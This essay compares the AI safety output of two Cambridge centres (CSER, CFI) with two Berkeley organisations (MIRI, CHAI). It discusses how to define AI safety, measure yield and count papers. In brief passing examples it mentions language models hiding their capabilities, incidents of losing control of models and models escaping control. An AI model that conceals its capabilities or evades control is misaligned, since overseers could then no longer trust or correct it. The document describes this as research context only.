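# Comparing the AI safety results of broad academic centres and specialist alignment organisations

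## The organisations and what they produce

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, above all from systems too capable for their makers to control reliably. Some of this work comes from broad-mandate centres, which either study AI as one subject among several or treat safety as one part of a wider study of AI. Two well-known examples are the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), both in Cambridge. Other work comes from alignment-focused organisations, which were founded mainly to make advanced AI systems safe. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend. The usual examples of these organisations are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), both in Berkeley, California.

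A donor with money to give, a university deciding whether to keep a centre going and a historian of the field all run into the same question. Did money given to a Cambridge centre buy as much AI safety as the same sum given to MIRI or CHAI? The quantity they want is AI safety yield, the reduction in risk from AI that an organisation's work brings about, per unit of money or staff time:

yield = reduction in risk from AI ÷ money or staff time spent

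The denominator of that fraction can be taken from accounts, but the numerator is much harder to measure, because nobody observes a reduction in risk directly and organisations mostly publish lists of things they have made. Output is what an organisation produces, outcome is what others do differently because of it, and impact is what that changes in the world. If a research group publishes a test that detects when language models hide their capabilities, the test is an output. If a company runs the test and postpones a release as a result, the postponement is an outcome. The impact is the harm that the postponement prevented, which may be none if the model was harmless or a competitor released a similar one a week later.

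The work also divides by subject into technical safety and meta safety. Technical safety is research on designing and understanding AI systems so that they behave as intended. Meta safety is research on the conditions under which AI is built and used, and it includes governance, forecasting and policy. It was never quite right, and by late 2026 is misleading, to assign meta safety to Cambridge and technical safety to Berkeley, as people who compare the four organisations often do.

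### Two centres in Cambridge

CSER is the older of the Cambridge pair. The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded it in 2012, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It studies any risk that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including engineered pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and very large volcanic eruptions as well as AI. Staff write academic papers, run scenario exercises, advise officials and, increasingly, teach. Since November 2023 CSER has been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* announced the institute as a union of CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI within the School of Arts and Humanities.

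The centre's future now depends partly on teaching. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), a job advertisement, offered the directorship for one year only and made the case for a permanent post conditional on the success of a new master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. The course covers what drives global catastrophes, how policymakers might reduce them, and what distinguishes rigorous research on extreme events from irresponsible research. As of December 2026, the University of Cambridge is taking applications for entry in October 2027, and it also offers a PhD in the subject. Teaching posts are still not fully secure. When the university advertised an assistant professorship to help teach the MPhil, it initially had funds for three years.

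The new director, S. M. Amadae, arrived in March 2025 from the University of Helsinki. She succeeded Matthew Connelly, a historian who left for Columbia University. Her staff profile at the Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Sonja Amadae*, describes her as a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change and collective action, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. The University of Cambridge's news index, *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*, lists one story, from May 2026, about an open course on nuclear weapons.

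A donor who cares only about AI would therefore also be funding a good deal of work on other subjects, and it is hard to say how much of the centre's work is on AI. For example, before joining CSER, Amadae wrote a chapter on machine learning and nuclear weapons with Shahar Avin, a researcher there, which could count as work on either subject. Claims about results are also hard to divide by subject. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* credits CSER with leading governments and AI businesses worldwide to introduce measures that reduce existential risk. This claim about outcomes comes from the researchers' employer and covers all kinds of existential risk together.

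CFI grew out of CSER. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, developed the proposal with the university, and in December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, granted £10 million (about $15 million) over ten years. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) put long-term AI safety at the core of the plan. But CFI's remit was broader than CSER's AI work, which concentrated on catastrophe and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It included topics such as autonomous weapons and philosophical questions about different kinds of mind. Price led the centre from Cambridge, with "spokes" at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

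The research programmes that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) listed in 2024 included one on making AI's long-term development demonstrably safe, and others on fairness and accountability, the stories that cultures tell about AI, and AI in creative work. By late 2023, CFI was also running two master's courses, one in AI ethics and society and one in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms.

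CFI opened in 2016, so the original ten-year term of its Leverhulme funding ends about now. Cambridge does not appear to have announced a single grant to replace it, and the university's published material suggests a mix of income from teaching, projects and gifts. The University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* advertised a one-year post at three days a week from January 2026, with duties that include fundraising and a "growing portfolio of teaching programmes". The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* presents the centre to possible donors. Ten years of assured money let a centre hire for long and uncertain research in a way that a one-year post does not, though none of this shows that CFI is in difficulty.

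CFI does technical research as well as ethics. Its Kinds of Intelligence programme studies machines, humans and other animals together. According to Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, the programme starts from the problem that intelligence is notoriously hard to define, which makes it hard to say when a machine has general intelligence. The OECD's *Lucy Cheke* profiles the psychologist who directed the programme in 2022. Cheke had spent years testing learning and memory in animals and children before turning to AI agents, with an emphasis on the pattern of results rather than the total score.

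The pattern of an agent's results matters for safety, as well as its total score. Two agents might each solve 70 out of 100 tasks, one with scattered failures and the other failing every task in which an object passes out of sight. Only the second agent's results indicate a particular missing ability, which an engineer could use to predict where the agent will fail next. Work of this sort is research on understanding AI systems, so it belongs to technical safety.

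### Two organisations in Berkeley

MIRI is an independent nonprofit known for its focus on alignment, but it did not begin with that focus. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He had assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals, but decided that this was wrong, and by about 2003 had turned the institute to the problem of building such a system without disaster. For years it typically produced mathematical theory about how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on a more engineering-heavy programme and left much of that work unpublished.

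MIRI then began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and moved into communications and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). Its donors now pay for different work. MIRI made the change because it had concluded that alignment research, its own and the whole field's, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It considered a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend work on the most advanced systems. Many researchers dispute that forecast.

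MIRI (2025) told donors that it had two main teams by the end of 2025. A communications team of about seven people had spent most of its effort on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, that reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. A governance team had drafted a treaty, and then a fuller international agreement, to halt the race to superintelligence. It had also studied whether anyone could monitor the computing power a halt would have to cover. MIRI continued a small amount of in-house alignment research. It also reported that members of the US Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, but acknowledged that it did not yet know how much action would follow. Under the definitions above, the book is an output, and its reported influence on members of Congress is at most the beginning of an outcome.

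MIRI has kept to its new direction through 2026. In the autumn it was publishing policy memos, including a compilation of Chinese officials' statements in favour of international coordination on AI, and promoting AI StopWatch, its new channel for news and analysis.

CHAI is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, founded in 2016 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to work on the technical foundations of safe and beneficial AI. It is most closely associated with the assistance game, a mathematical model of a machine that must serve a person's preferences without initially knowing what they are. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to observe the person, ask questions and accept correction. Like other university computer science groups, CHAI mainly produces conference papers and trains doctoral students. It also holds a yearly gathering for the field.

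CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to a gathering on the Californian coast in June 2026. The call for posters began with provably beneficial AI and also listed interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), formal verification, AI governance, AI ethics and the societal effects of AI. This shows that the organisers count those subjects as part of AI safety, but it is weak evidence of how CHAI's own staff spend their time.

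### Projects as the unit of comparison

European law is a good test of the old division of labour. The European Union's AI Act regulates, among other things, general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents. In 2024 and 2025 MIRI's governance team joined the working groups on a code of practice under the Act, hoping to make the rules more relevant to the danger of misaligned AI. The European Commission recruited a Scientific Panel of 60 people, whom it calls "leading technical experts", to help enforce the Act. They alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to evaluate models. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026 the panel discussed incidents in which people had lost control of models, and whether people can still monitor what models do.

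The Institute for Technology and Humanity reported that three of the 60 are CFI academics: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo. Two more are former CFI members, and the panel has nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair. On this one law, the Berkeley institute has worked on the wording of rules, while academics from the Cambridge centre advise on how to test AI systems. Their reputations would suggest the opposite roles. The example is limited because panel members serve in a personal capacity and Ó hÉigeartaigh's own field is governance.

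Sorting by type of institution works little better, because CHAI is both a university centre and an alignment-focused organisation. If CSER and MIRI have different yields, the cause might be the breadth of CSER's mandate, the teaching duties and short contracts of university life, or simply the choice of projects. Comparing CFI with CHAI at least removes the difference in setting, since both are university centres, and both date from 2016. But the two are not fully separate. Russell led CFI's Berkeley spoke at the start, the original plan placed some of the new research posts at Berkeley, and Cambridge's advertisement for the 2026 directorship still lists Berkeley among the spokes. Some of the research that the Leverhulme Trust funded under Cambridge's name may therefore have been done in California.

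For these reasons the project is a better unit of comparison than the organisation. A project has a question, a period, a staff and a product, so it can be compared with another project of the same kind. For example, CFI's measurement of machine abilities can be compared with CHAI's work on the limits of current systems, and MIRI's draft agreement with a policy proposal from CSER. The period matters because an organisation's work can change. Donors to MIRI supported alignment research in 2018 and a book campaign and treaty drafting in 2025, so a single figure for MIRI's results would average two different kinds of work. In both 2024 and 2025, MIRI's staff told donors that they did not know how many of those who had funded the earlier work would fund the new work.

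Donors often give to an organisation as a whole and let its leaders choose the projects, so it is reasonable to object to assessing projects separately. Some of what donors fund, such as a good director or a place where students meet researchers, belongs to no particular project. An organisation's supporters may also be tempted to list only its successful projects. An estimate for a whole organisation over a stated period therefore has to include the projects that failed and assign each project its share of the common costs. It still has to start from the projects themselves, because budget headings don't always show what work they cover. In MIRI's 2026 budget, for example, the heading "Research" consists largely of governance work.

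## Whether ethics, governance and foresight work counts as AI safety

Comparing organisations project by project requires deciding which projects count as AI safety, and the field has no agreed definition. Researchers at CSER and CFI write about competition law, nuclear weapons, robots in films and the testing of language models. A reviewer who counts all of this work will get a very different total from one who counts only research on controlling advanced systems.

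There are three tests for whether ethics, governance or foresight work counts as AI safety. Under the motive test, work counts if its authors wrote it because they were worried about advanced AI. Under the content test, it counts if it addresses a recognised safety problem. Under the consequence test, it counts if it lowers the risk from AI, whatever its authors intended.

### Motive, content and consequence

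Riedel and Deibel used the motive test in their 2020 *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* to choose which research to list for donors. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Concern about transformative AI had to be the reason for a paper, but the paper did not have to mention it, since some researchers leave it out for the sake of appearances. Riedel and Deibel excluded any paper that someone would probably have written without that concern. Otherwise they would have had to list every paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Many researchers study these to improve or secure today's products.

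The rule suits donors, because funding a paper that others would have paid for anyway changes little. Besides considering motive, Riedel and Deibel required substantial content on safety and left out work aimed at the general public.

The content test needs a list of problems. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used one to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. It defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction and other catastrophic risks. A language model applied this definition to each title and abstract. Silva and Oduro are critics who wanted to show that the field neglects racism. They deliberately chose a narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks oblige them to act.

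AI safety yield is a reduction in risk, so only the consequence test measures what a donor is trying to achieve. It is also the hardest test to apply.

Three papers, from CSER, CFI and CHAI, show how much verdicts on what counts as AI safety can differ. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield of CSER published *AI & Antitrust* in 2021. Companies racing to build powerful AI may cut corners on safety, so many researchers want them to cooperate, such as by sharing safety findings or agreeing to hold back a dangerous system. But competition law forbids many agreements between rivals. Hua and Belfield examined which proposed forms of cooperation might break the law, mainly in the European Union, and suggested ways to reduce the legal risk.

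In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of CFI observed that humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images and films mostly present intelligent machines as white, in colour or ethnicity. They argued that one reason is a habit of associating intelligence, professionalism and power with white people. They thought the pattern could worsen bias and direct people's concern to the wrong problems.

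Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell of CHAI published *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* in 2021. They studied how an observer can work out what people care about from the decisions they make under uncertainty. Suppose that a doctor weighs the harm of missing an illness against the harm of treating a healthy person. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, the doctor treats when

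p × (harm of a missed illness) > (1 − p) × (harm of needless treatment)

If a doctor treats patients with a 30% chance of illness but not those with a 20% chance, an observer can infer that the doctor considers a missed illness between about 2.3 and 4 times as bad as needless treatment. If every patient had either a 1% or a 99% chance of illness, the doctor would make the same choices at any ratio between 1/99 and 99, so the observer would learn very little. Laidlaw and Russell showed mathematically that preferences can be easier to learn when decisions are more uncertain. This result is useful for building machines that serve preferences nobody has written down.

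| Paper | Motive test | Content test | Consequence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and Belfield, on antitrust | Passes | Passes if the list includes governance | Depends on whether companies cooperate more, and to what end |
| Cave and Dihal, on portrayals of AI | Fails | Passes only if the list includes harm from stereotypes | Probably small and indirect |
| Laidlaw and Russell, on learning preferences | Unclear | Passes | Depends on whether developers use the result, and for what |

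The motive test works best on the two Cambridge papers. Hardly anyone would ask whether competition law blocks cooperation on safety without first worrying about safety. Cave and Dihal's subject is racism, and their argument does not require AI to become dangerous. Laidlaw and Russell's 2021 paper is harder to judge. Russell founded CHAI out of concern about advanced AI, but a statistician with no interest in AI risk could have written the paper. Economists had inferred preferences from choices for decades, and Russell and Andrew Ng published algorithms for learning goals from behaviour in 2000, sixteen years before CHAI opened. Riedel and Deibel conceded that judging motive is "inherently subjective", and here the result may depend on whether the reviewer knows Russell's opinions.

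Silva and Oduro's checks on their own method suggest how much reviewers might disagree. They used two language models to rate how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper in a sample. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.46 for centrality and 0.89 for whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all. Kappa runs low when most items get the same label, as happened with centrality, but a measure that allows for this still gave 0.79 for centrality and 0.97 for subject. The ratings also covered only the purposes that authors state in an abstract, which should be easier to judge than their actual reasons for writing.

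In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to using stated purpose at all to decide what counts as AI safety. Two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, and only one might present its results as a lesson about dangerous future systems. Whether the lesson holds depends on how closely future systems resemble current ones, not on how either team presents its results. In practice, they argue, the researchers who add this framing are those who already think the field should focus on catastrophe, so a rule that rewards it excludes other researchers.

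A reviewer who uses the content test can ignore what authors think, but the result depends on which topics are listed as safety. Silva and Oduro's rules draw fine distinctions. They put research on social bias in language models under ethics unless its authors treat it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They count interpretability as safety if it yields general insight into how models reason, even when the model is a toy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader safety class than Silva and Oduro's, which included robustness and the explanation of models' decisions. A content test also doesn't measure quality, so a useless paper on a listed topic counts as much as a useful one.

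Under the consequence test, it can be unclear whether work reduces harm or increases it. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) compares safety measures to equipment that lets a rock climber who is bound to fall climb higher first, which makes the fall worse. Suppose that safety work halves the chance of a disaster but encourages people to rely on AI so heavily that the disaster would be ten times as large. Expected harm then rises fivefold. The argument assumes that failure will come eventually and that safety measures mostly postpone it until systems are more powerful, so a reader who thinks careful work can prevent failure altogether need not accept it.

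The same uncertainty affects ordinary papers. A lawful way for AI companies to cooperate might let them slow down together, or it might give large companies a pretext to keep out a competitor. Better preference learning could make a powerful system easier to correct, but it could also make a product more attractive and speed up the development of a more powerful one.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

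Much of the disagreement about what counts as AI safety comes from an older dispute over priorities. Researchers often call harms from existing systems, such as biased hiring software or loss of privacy, near-term, and dangers from much more capable systems long-term. On the narrow view, AI safety includes only work on the long-term dangers or, at its broadest, work on catastrophe.

The obvious argument for limiting AI safety to extinction risk is the scale of the harm. In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues cease to matter. Silva and Oduro quote this remark as an example of what is wrong with the field.

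A better argument rests on incentives. If a faulty driverless car kills a few people, its maker must answer to customers, insurers and courts. These pressures do much less to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody to hold the maker responsible. A donor who fears such a disaster should therefore fund the work that companies and ordinary research funders have least reason to support. Making a hiring system fairer may be well worth doing, but it would do little to make a superhuman system easier to control, unless it taught researchers something about how AI systems can learn human values.

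Supporters of the narrow view also worry that near-term concerns will displace concern about catastrophe. When critics press a company about losing control of its models, its managers can reply that they take AI ethics seriously and have a team working on privacy. Weak arguments about near-term harm may also discredit stronger ones about catastrophe. A person who hears that AI will cause mass unemployment, and thinks the claim is exaggerated, may dismiss all calls for caution. Some researchers defend near-term work as a way to draw people towards the larger problem, but they are not being candid with the people they recruit if they don't think the near-term problem matters much in itself.

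Researchers in AI ethics make the reverse complaint, that attention to unlikely but enormous risks takes talent, money and publicity away from harms that people, often from marginalised groups, already suffer. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument.

If either complaint were true of research, one kind of work should decline as the other grows. Silva and Oduro's counts mostly do not show this. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers at the ten conferences. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%. The large ethics literature evidently did not stop safety research from growing, and that growth did not shrink ethics research overall, although the share of ethics papers at the main machine learning and language conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. However, these counts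 cover only papers, and ministers' time and donors' money may be scarcer than places at conferences that nearly tripled in size.

Excluding ethics, as the narrow view does, would not leave a donor with only work specific to catastrophe, because most of the remaining research applies to ordinary failures too. In the same counts by Silva and Oduro, interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) made up 72% of the safety papers. Research on controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk made up only 28 papers, or 1.3%, though much of it appears in preprints, workshops and company reports, which they did not cover.

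Several researchers with Cambridge connections have argued for a broader view. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division into near-term and long-term camps a mistake. They argued that the problems are connected, and that the methods and institutions people develop for today's systems can shape how they handle later ones. For example, learning to see why a model refused a loan can help an engineer work out why a more capable model gave a misleading answer.

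The history of the EU's AI Act gives this some support. The European Commission's 2021 proposal mainly covered particular uses of AI, in areas such as hiring, policing and infrastructure, and contained no specific duties for makers of general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during negotiations. So the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, which now discuss loss of control, work under a law that officials first designed around more immediate harms.

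A supporter of the narrow view can answer that this connection doesn't make work on near-term harms an efficient way to get rules for general-purpose models. Someone who wanted those rules could have worked on them directly, as MIRI's governance team did when it joined the drafting of the code of practice. Legislators might also have passed a separate law for the largest models. One statute cannot show which route was more efficient, but it does show that early work on near-term harms can later matter for more extreme ones.

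Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that people who use the terms "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon or how lastingly its effects are felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Job losses, for example, could come from systems that exist today and still last for generations, on a scale that nobody can yet predict, so a study of them doesn't fit clearly under either term. The four questions make such a study easier to describe, but they do not refute the narrow view. A donor can accept all four and still hold that only work on extreme outcomes deserves funding. That rule is at least clear, and it would probably include Hua and Belfield's paper, even though the paper concerns current companies and current law.

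In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate on AI policy without settling their dispute. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which judges, for example, agree on a ruling while disagreeing about the principle behind it. A duty to report AI incidents might qualify, since one supporter might want to learn about wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and another might want early signs of models escaping control.

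The two supporters want different things once officials have to decide details such as which incidents companies must report and how many inspectors will read the reports. Their shared support also doesn't tell someone measuring yield how much of the result to count as a reduction in catastrophic risk. Stix and Maas give a good reason for the camps to work together, but it is a weaker reason for a donor to treat their projects as equivalent.

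### Recent definitions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most direct argument for a broad definition. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. They compare this with two narrower conceptions. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

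They judge each definition by how well it explains why central examples of AI safety research belong together, and by whether using it would reduce harm. On explanation, they point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so a definition that separates the two harms obscures their common cause. The Engineering Conception leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, which has been central to the field from the start.

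Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community organised around each definition and compare the effects on harm. They argue that the community that ranks projects only by expected harm reduction should do best, because the others rule out some useful projects and experts in advance. One worry is that work on catastrophe would then lose priority. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect that it would not.

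Their reply depends on the community being able to rank projects by merit, but they also note that research on existing systems is much easier to assess than research on future ones. Even a committee that tried to rank both fairly might favour whatever it could measure. A separate budget for research on catastrophic risks is one way to guard against that. In any case, a donor can accept the broad definition of the field and still fund only that research.

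The Safety Conception still excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on AI that improves democracy rather than just avoiding damage. Some of the work one would expect from CFI falls into these categories. Like Riedel and Deibel's test, the Safety Conception judges a project by what it aims at, but it accepts a much wider range of aims. *The Whiteness of AI*, for example, counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception but not under their test.

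Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone* by reviewing the literature. They searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed the citations of 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383, which they sorted by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and other groups covered adversarial attacks, unsafe exploration by learning agents and poor monitoring. Only some papers in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues the older tradition of making aircraft, medicines and software safe, and that people should stop treating existential risk as its defining concern.

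The search terms explain part of that result. A paper qualified for the first stage if it concerned AI and used a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the standard word for a classifier that copes with noise. The review also excluded online forums and most preprints, where much research on catastrophic risk first appears. It shows that many engineers publish under the name of safety without any interest in extinction, but donors concerned about extinction still have to decide how to count those papers.

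The second edition of the government-backed *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The writers dropped these topics after a long consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel.

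The 2026 report still covers scams, fake intimate images, lost jobs and people's growing dependence on AI companions, all of which concern systems in use today, so its scope is not a return to the old division between near-term and long-term work. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, the report sets its scope by how advanced the AI is and leaves the other three questions open. Prunkl was one of the two lead writers, Stix belonged to the writing group, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and Maas were informal reviewers. People who argued for joining the two camps were evidently willing to work within this scope, though their involvement doesn't show that they agreed with it.

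Because the report's scope changed, a study of algorithmic bias would have fallen within it in January 2025 but outside it in February 2026, even though neither the study nor the harm had changed. A reviewer who uses an official definition to compare organisations should therefore state which year's version it is.

### Links between the ethics and safety literatures

The boundary between safety and ethics would matter less if the same people did both kinds of work. To test whether they do, Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the 102,329 presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed papers that matched only one field's keywords as pure safety or pure ethics, and 609 papers, or 9.5%, matched both.

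Roytburg and Miller found that among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety and ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The separation is real, but it looks less severe than a schism, because 51% of the 4,564 had work that matched keywords from both fields.

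Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connections are fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few very prolific co-authors, as in many research networks, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat each other's field. It covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the concerns of both. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Another 72 set both fields' concerns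 side by side without connecting them, 59 connected them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

The exact counts are uncertain because the researchers' own scores for a sample agreed only modestly with the model's, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores. Disengagement also doesn't imply hostility, since someone who studies noisy images has little reason to discuss fairness.

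The subjects of the 59 connecting papers are more useful for comparing the organisations. About 31% dealt with moral reasoning, and 25% with learning or modelling rewards, the numerical goals people give AI systems. Each subject accounted for about 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 addressed robustness to attack, which appeared in a fifth of the disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the shared interest in learning human values perhaps the most striking overlap between ethics, where researchers ask whose values a system should adopt, and safety, where they ask how it can learn them.

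This is CHAI's main subject, so some of its most characteristic research lies close to the supposed boundary. Someone comparing CHAI with CFI can reduce the boundary's effect by sorting every paper twice, once with a narrow list such as Silva and Oduro's and once with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. Laidlaw and Russell's paper would count both times, as would Hua and Belfield's in a comparison that included CSER. Cave and Dihal's would count only under the broad definition. If the same centre leads on both totals, the dispute over definitions does not affect the order. If the order changes, donors have to decide which harms they are paying to reduce before they can use either total.

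## Counting papers and citations across fields

After choosing a definition of AI safety, a reviewer can count the items each organisation has produced that fit it. Counting takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and the reviewer doesn't need to understand the papers. But the reviewer has to decide which formats to include, how to divide credit for joint papers between organisations, and how to allow for fields that cite at very different rates. These decisions can change which organisation ranks first.

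### The Riedel and Deibel database

The database that Riedel and Deibel released in 2020 has a core of about 360 items, produced by 17 organisations between 2016 and 2020. The 17 include CSER, CFI, CHAI and MIRI, the company laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024. The items are journal articles, conference papers, books, theses, reports and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The database also holds about 570 other items, such as blog posts, older papers and work from other institutions. Riedel and Deibel left these out of most of their analysis because coverage of them was patchy.

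To find papers, the researchers searched existing reviews and emailed the organisations, nearly all of which replied. The researchers generally credited a paper to an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or if the paper thanked it for funding.

This method finds organisations' papers well but is bad at finding those by a student outside the 17. In a comment on Riedel and Deibel's announcement, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt pointed to two 2019 papers by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, both about how well image classifiers cope with distorted pictures. The database included the one with co-authors at DeepMind but omitted the other, which had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. Riedel added the missing paper but expected to drop it at the next review, because its purpose seemed too near-term. The top place on the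 2019 list therefore depended on one borderline use of the motive test.

The choice of formats had an even larger effect. The table gives the number of technical safety items in the database under three rules. "Formal" items include preprints but not web content such as blog posts.

| What the rule includes | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal items from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
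| Formal items from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Formal items and web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in the first row. The pandemic might have delayed conference papers, but those on meta safety increased that year. Organisations might have been slow to report recent work, but that should have affected meta safety too. Riedel and Deibel decided not to examine how each organisation's output changed over time, and warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from any of the data.

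The rise in the last row is no more reliable. Riedel and Deibel did not say whether it covers all organisations or only the 17, their selection of posts was haphazard, and a typical post contains less research than a typical paper. Still, the table shows how a count of formal items could fall if an organisation's researchers moved from conference papers to forum posts, even if they did as much research as before. MIRI had a different problem, since by 2020 it kept most of its research private. Apart from blog posts, its only entries for that year were papers first released as preprints several years earlier.

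Riedel and Deibel named CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical safety. The list is a poor measure of CSER's work on AI, because much of that work concerns policy and so counts as meta safety.

### Dividing credit for joint papers

Many of the papers had more than one organisation behind them. Under full counting, each organisation gets one point for every paper it took part in, so a paper with three organisations adds three points to the field's total. Riedel and Deibel used fractional counting, which divides one point among the organisations:

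fractional count = Σ 1/kᵢ

Here kᵢ is the number of organisations that contributed to paper i, and the sum covers all the papers the organisation contributed to. Suppose centre A contributes to six papers, each with two partner organisations, while centre B writes three papers alone. Full counting gives A 6 points and B 3. Fractional counting gives A 6 × 1/3 = 2 points and B 3, so B leads. Riedel and Deibel divided citations in the same way, so if one of A's papers had 90 citations, A would receive 30.

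Fractional counting stops organisations from inflating their paper counts by adding each other's names, but equal shares are crude. If a paper has four authors at CHAI and one at CFI, each centre gets half the credit, whereas a split by authors would give CHAI four-fifths. Riedel and Deibel acknowledged that one organisation often deserves much more of the credit than another, but they had no practical way to find out which.

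Their list of 17 organisations also produces an odd result, because only those organisations could receive a share of a paper. CFI would get half a point for a paper that one of its researchers wrote with MIRI, but a full point if the same researcher wrote with four colleagues at an unlisted university.

Acknowledgements and affiliations can also change the result. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports researchers at other institutions, does not require them to mention its help. CHAI gets half the credit for a paper that acknowledges BERI, but all of it for one that received the same help and doesn't mention it. In Cambridge, a researcher who lists both CSER and CFI as affiliations splits the credit for a paper between them, even though no second team worked on it. A reviewer can avoid this split by treating the two centres as one, but can then no longer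 compare them.

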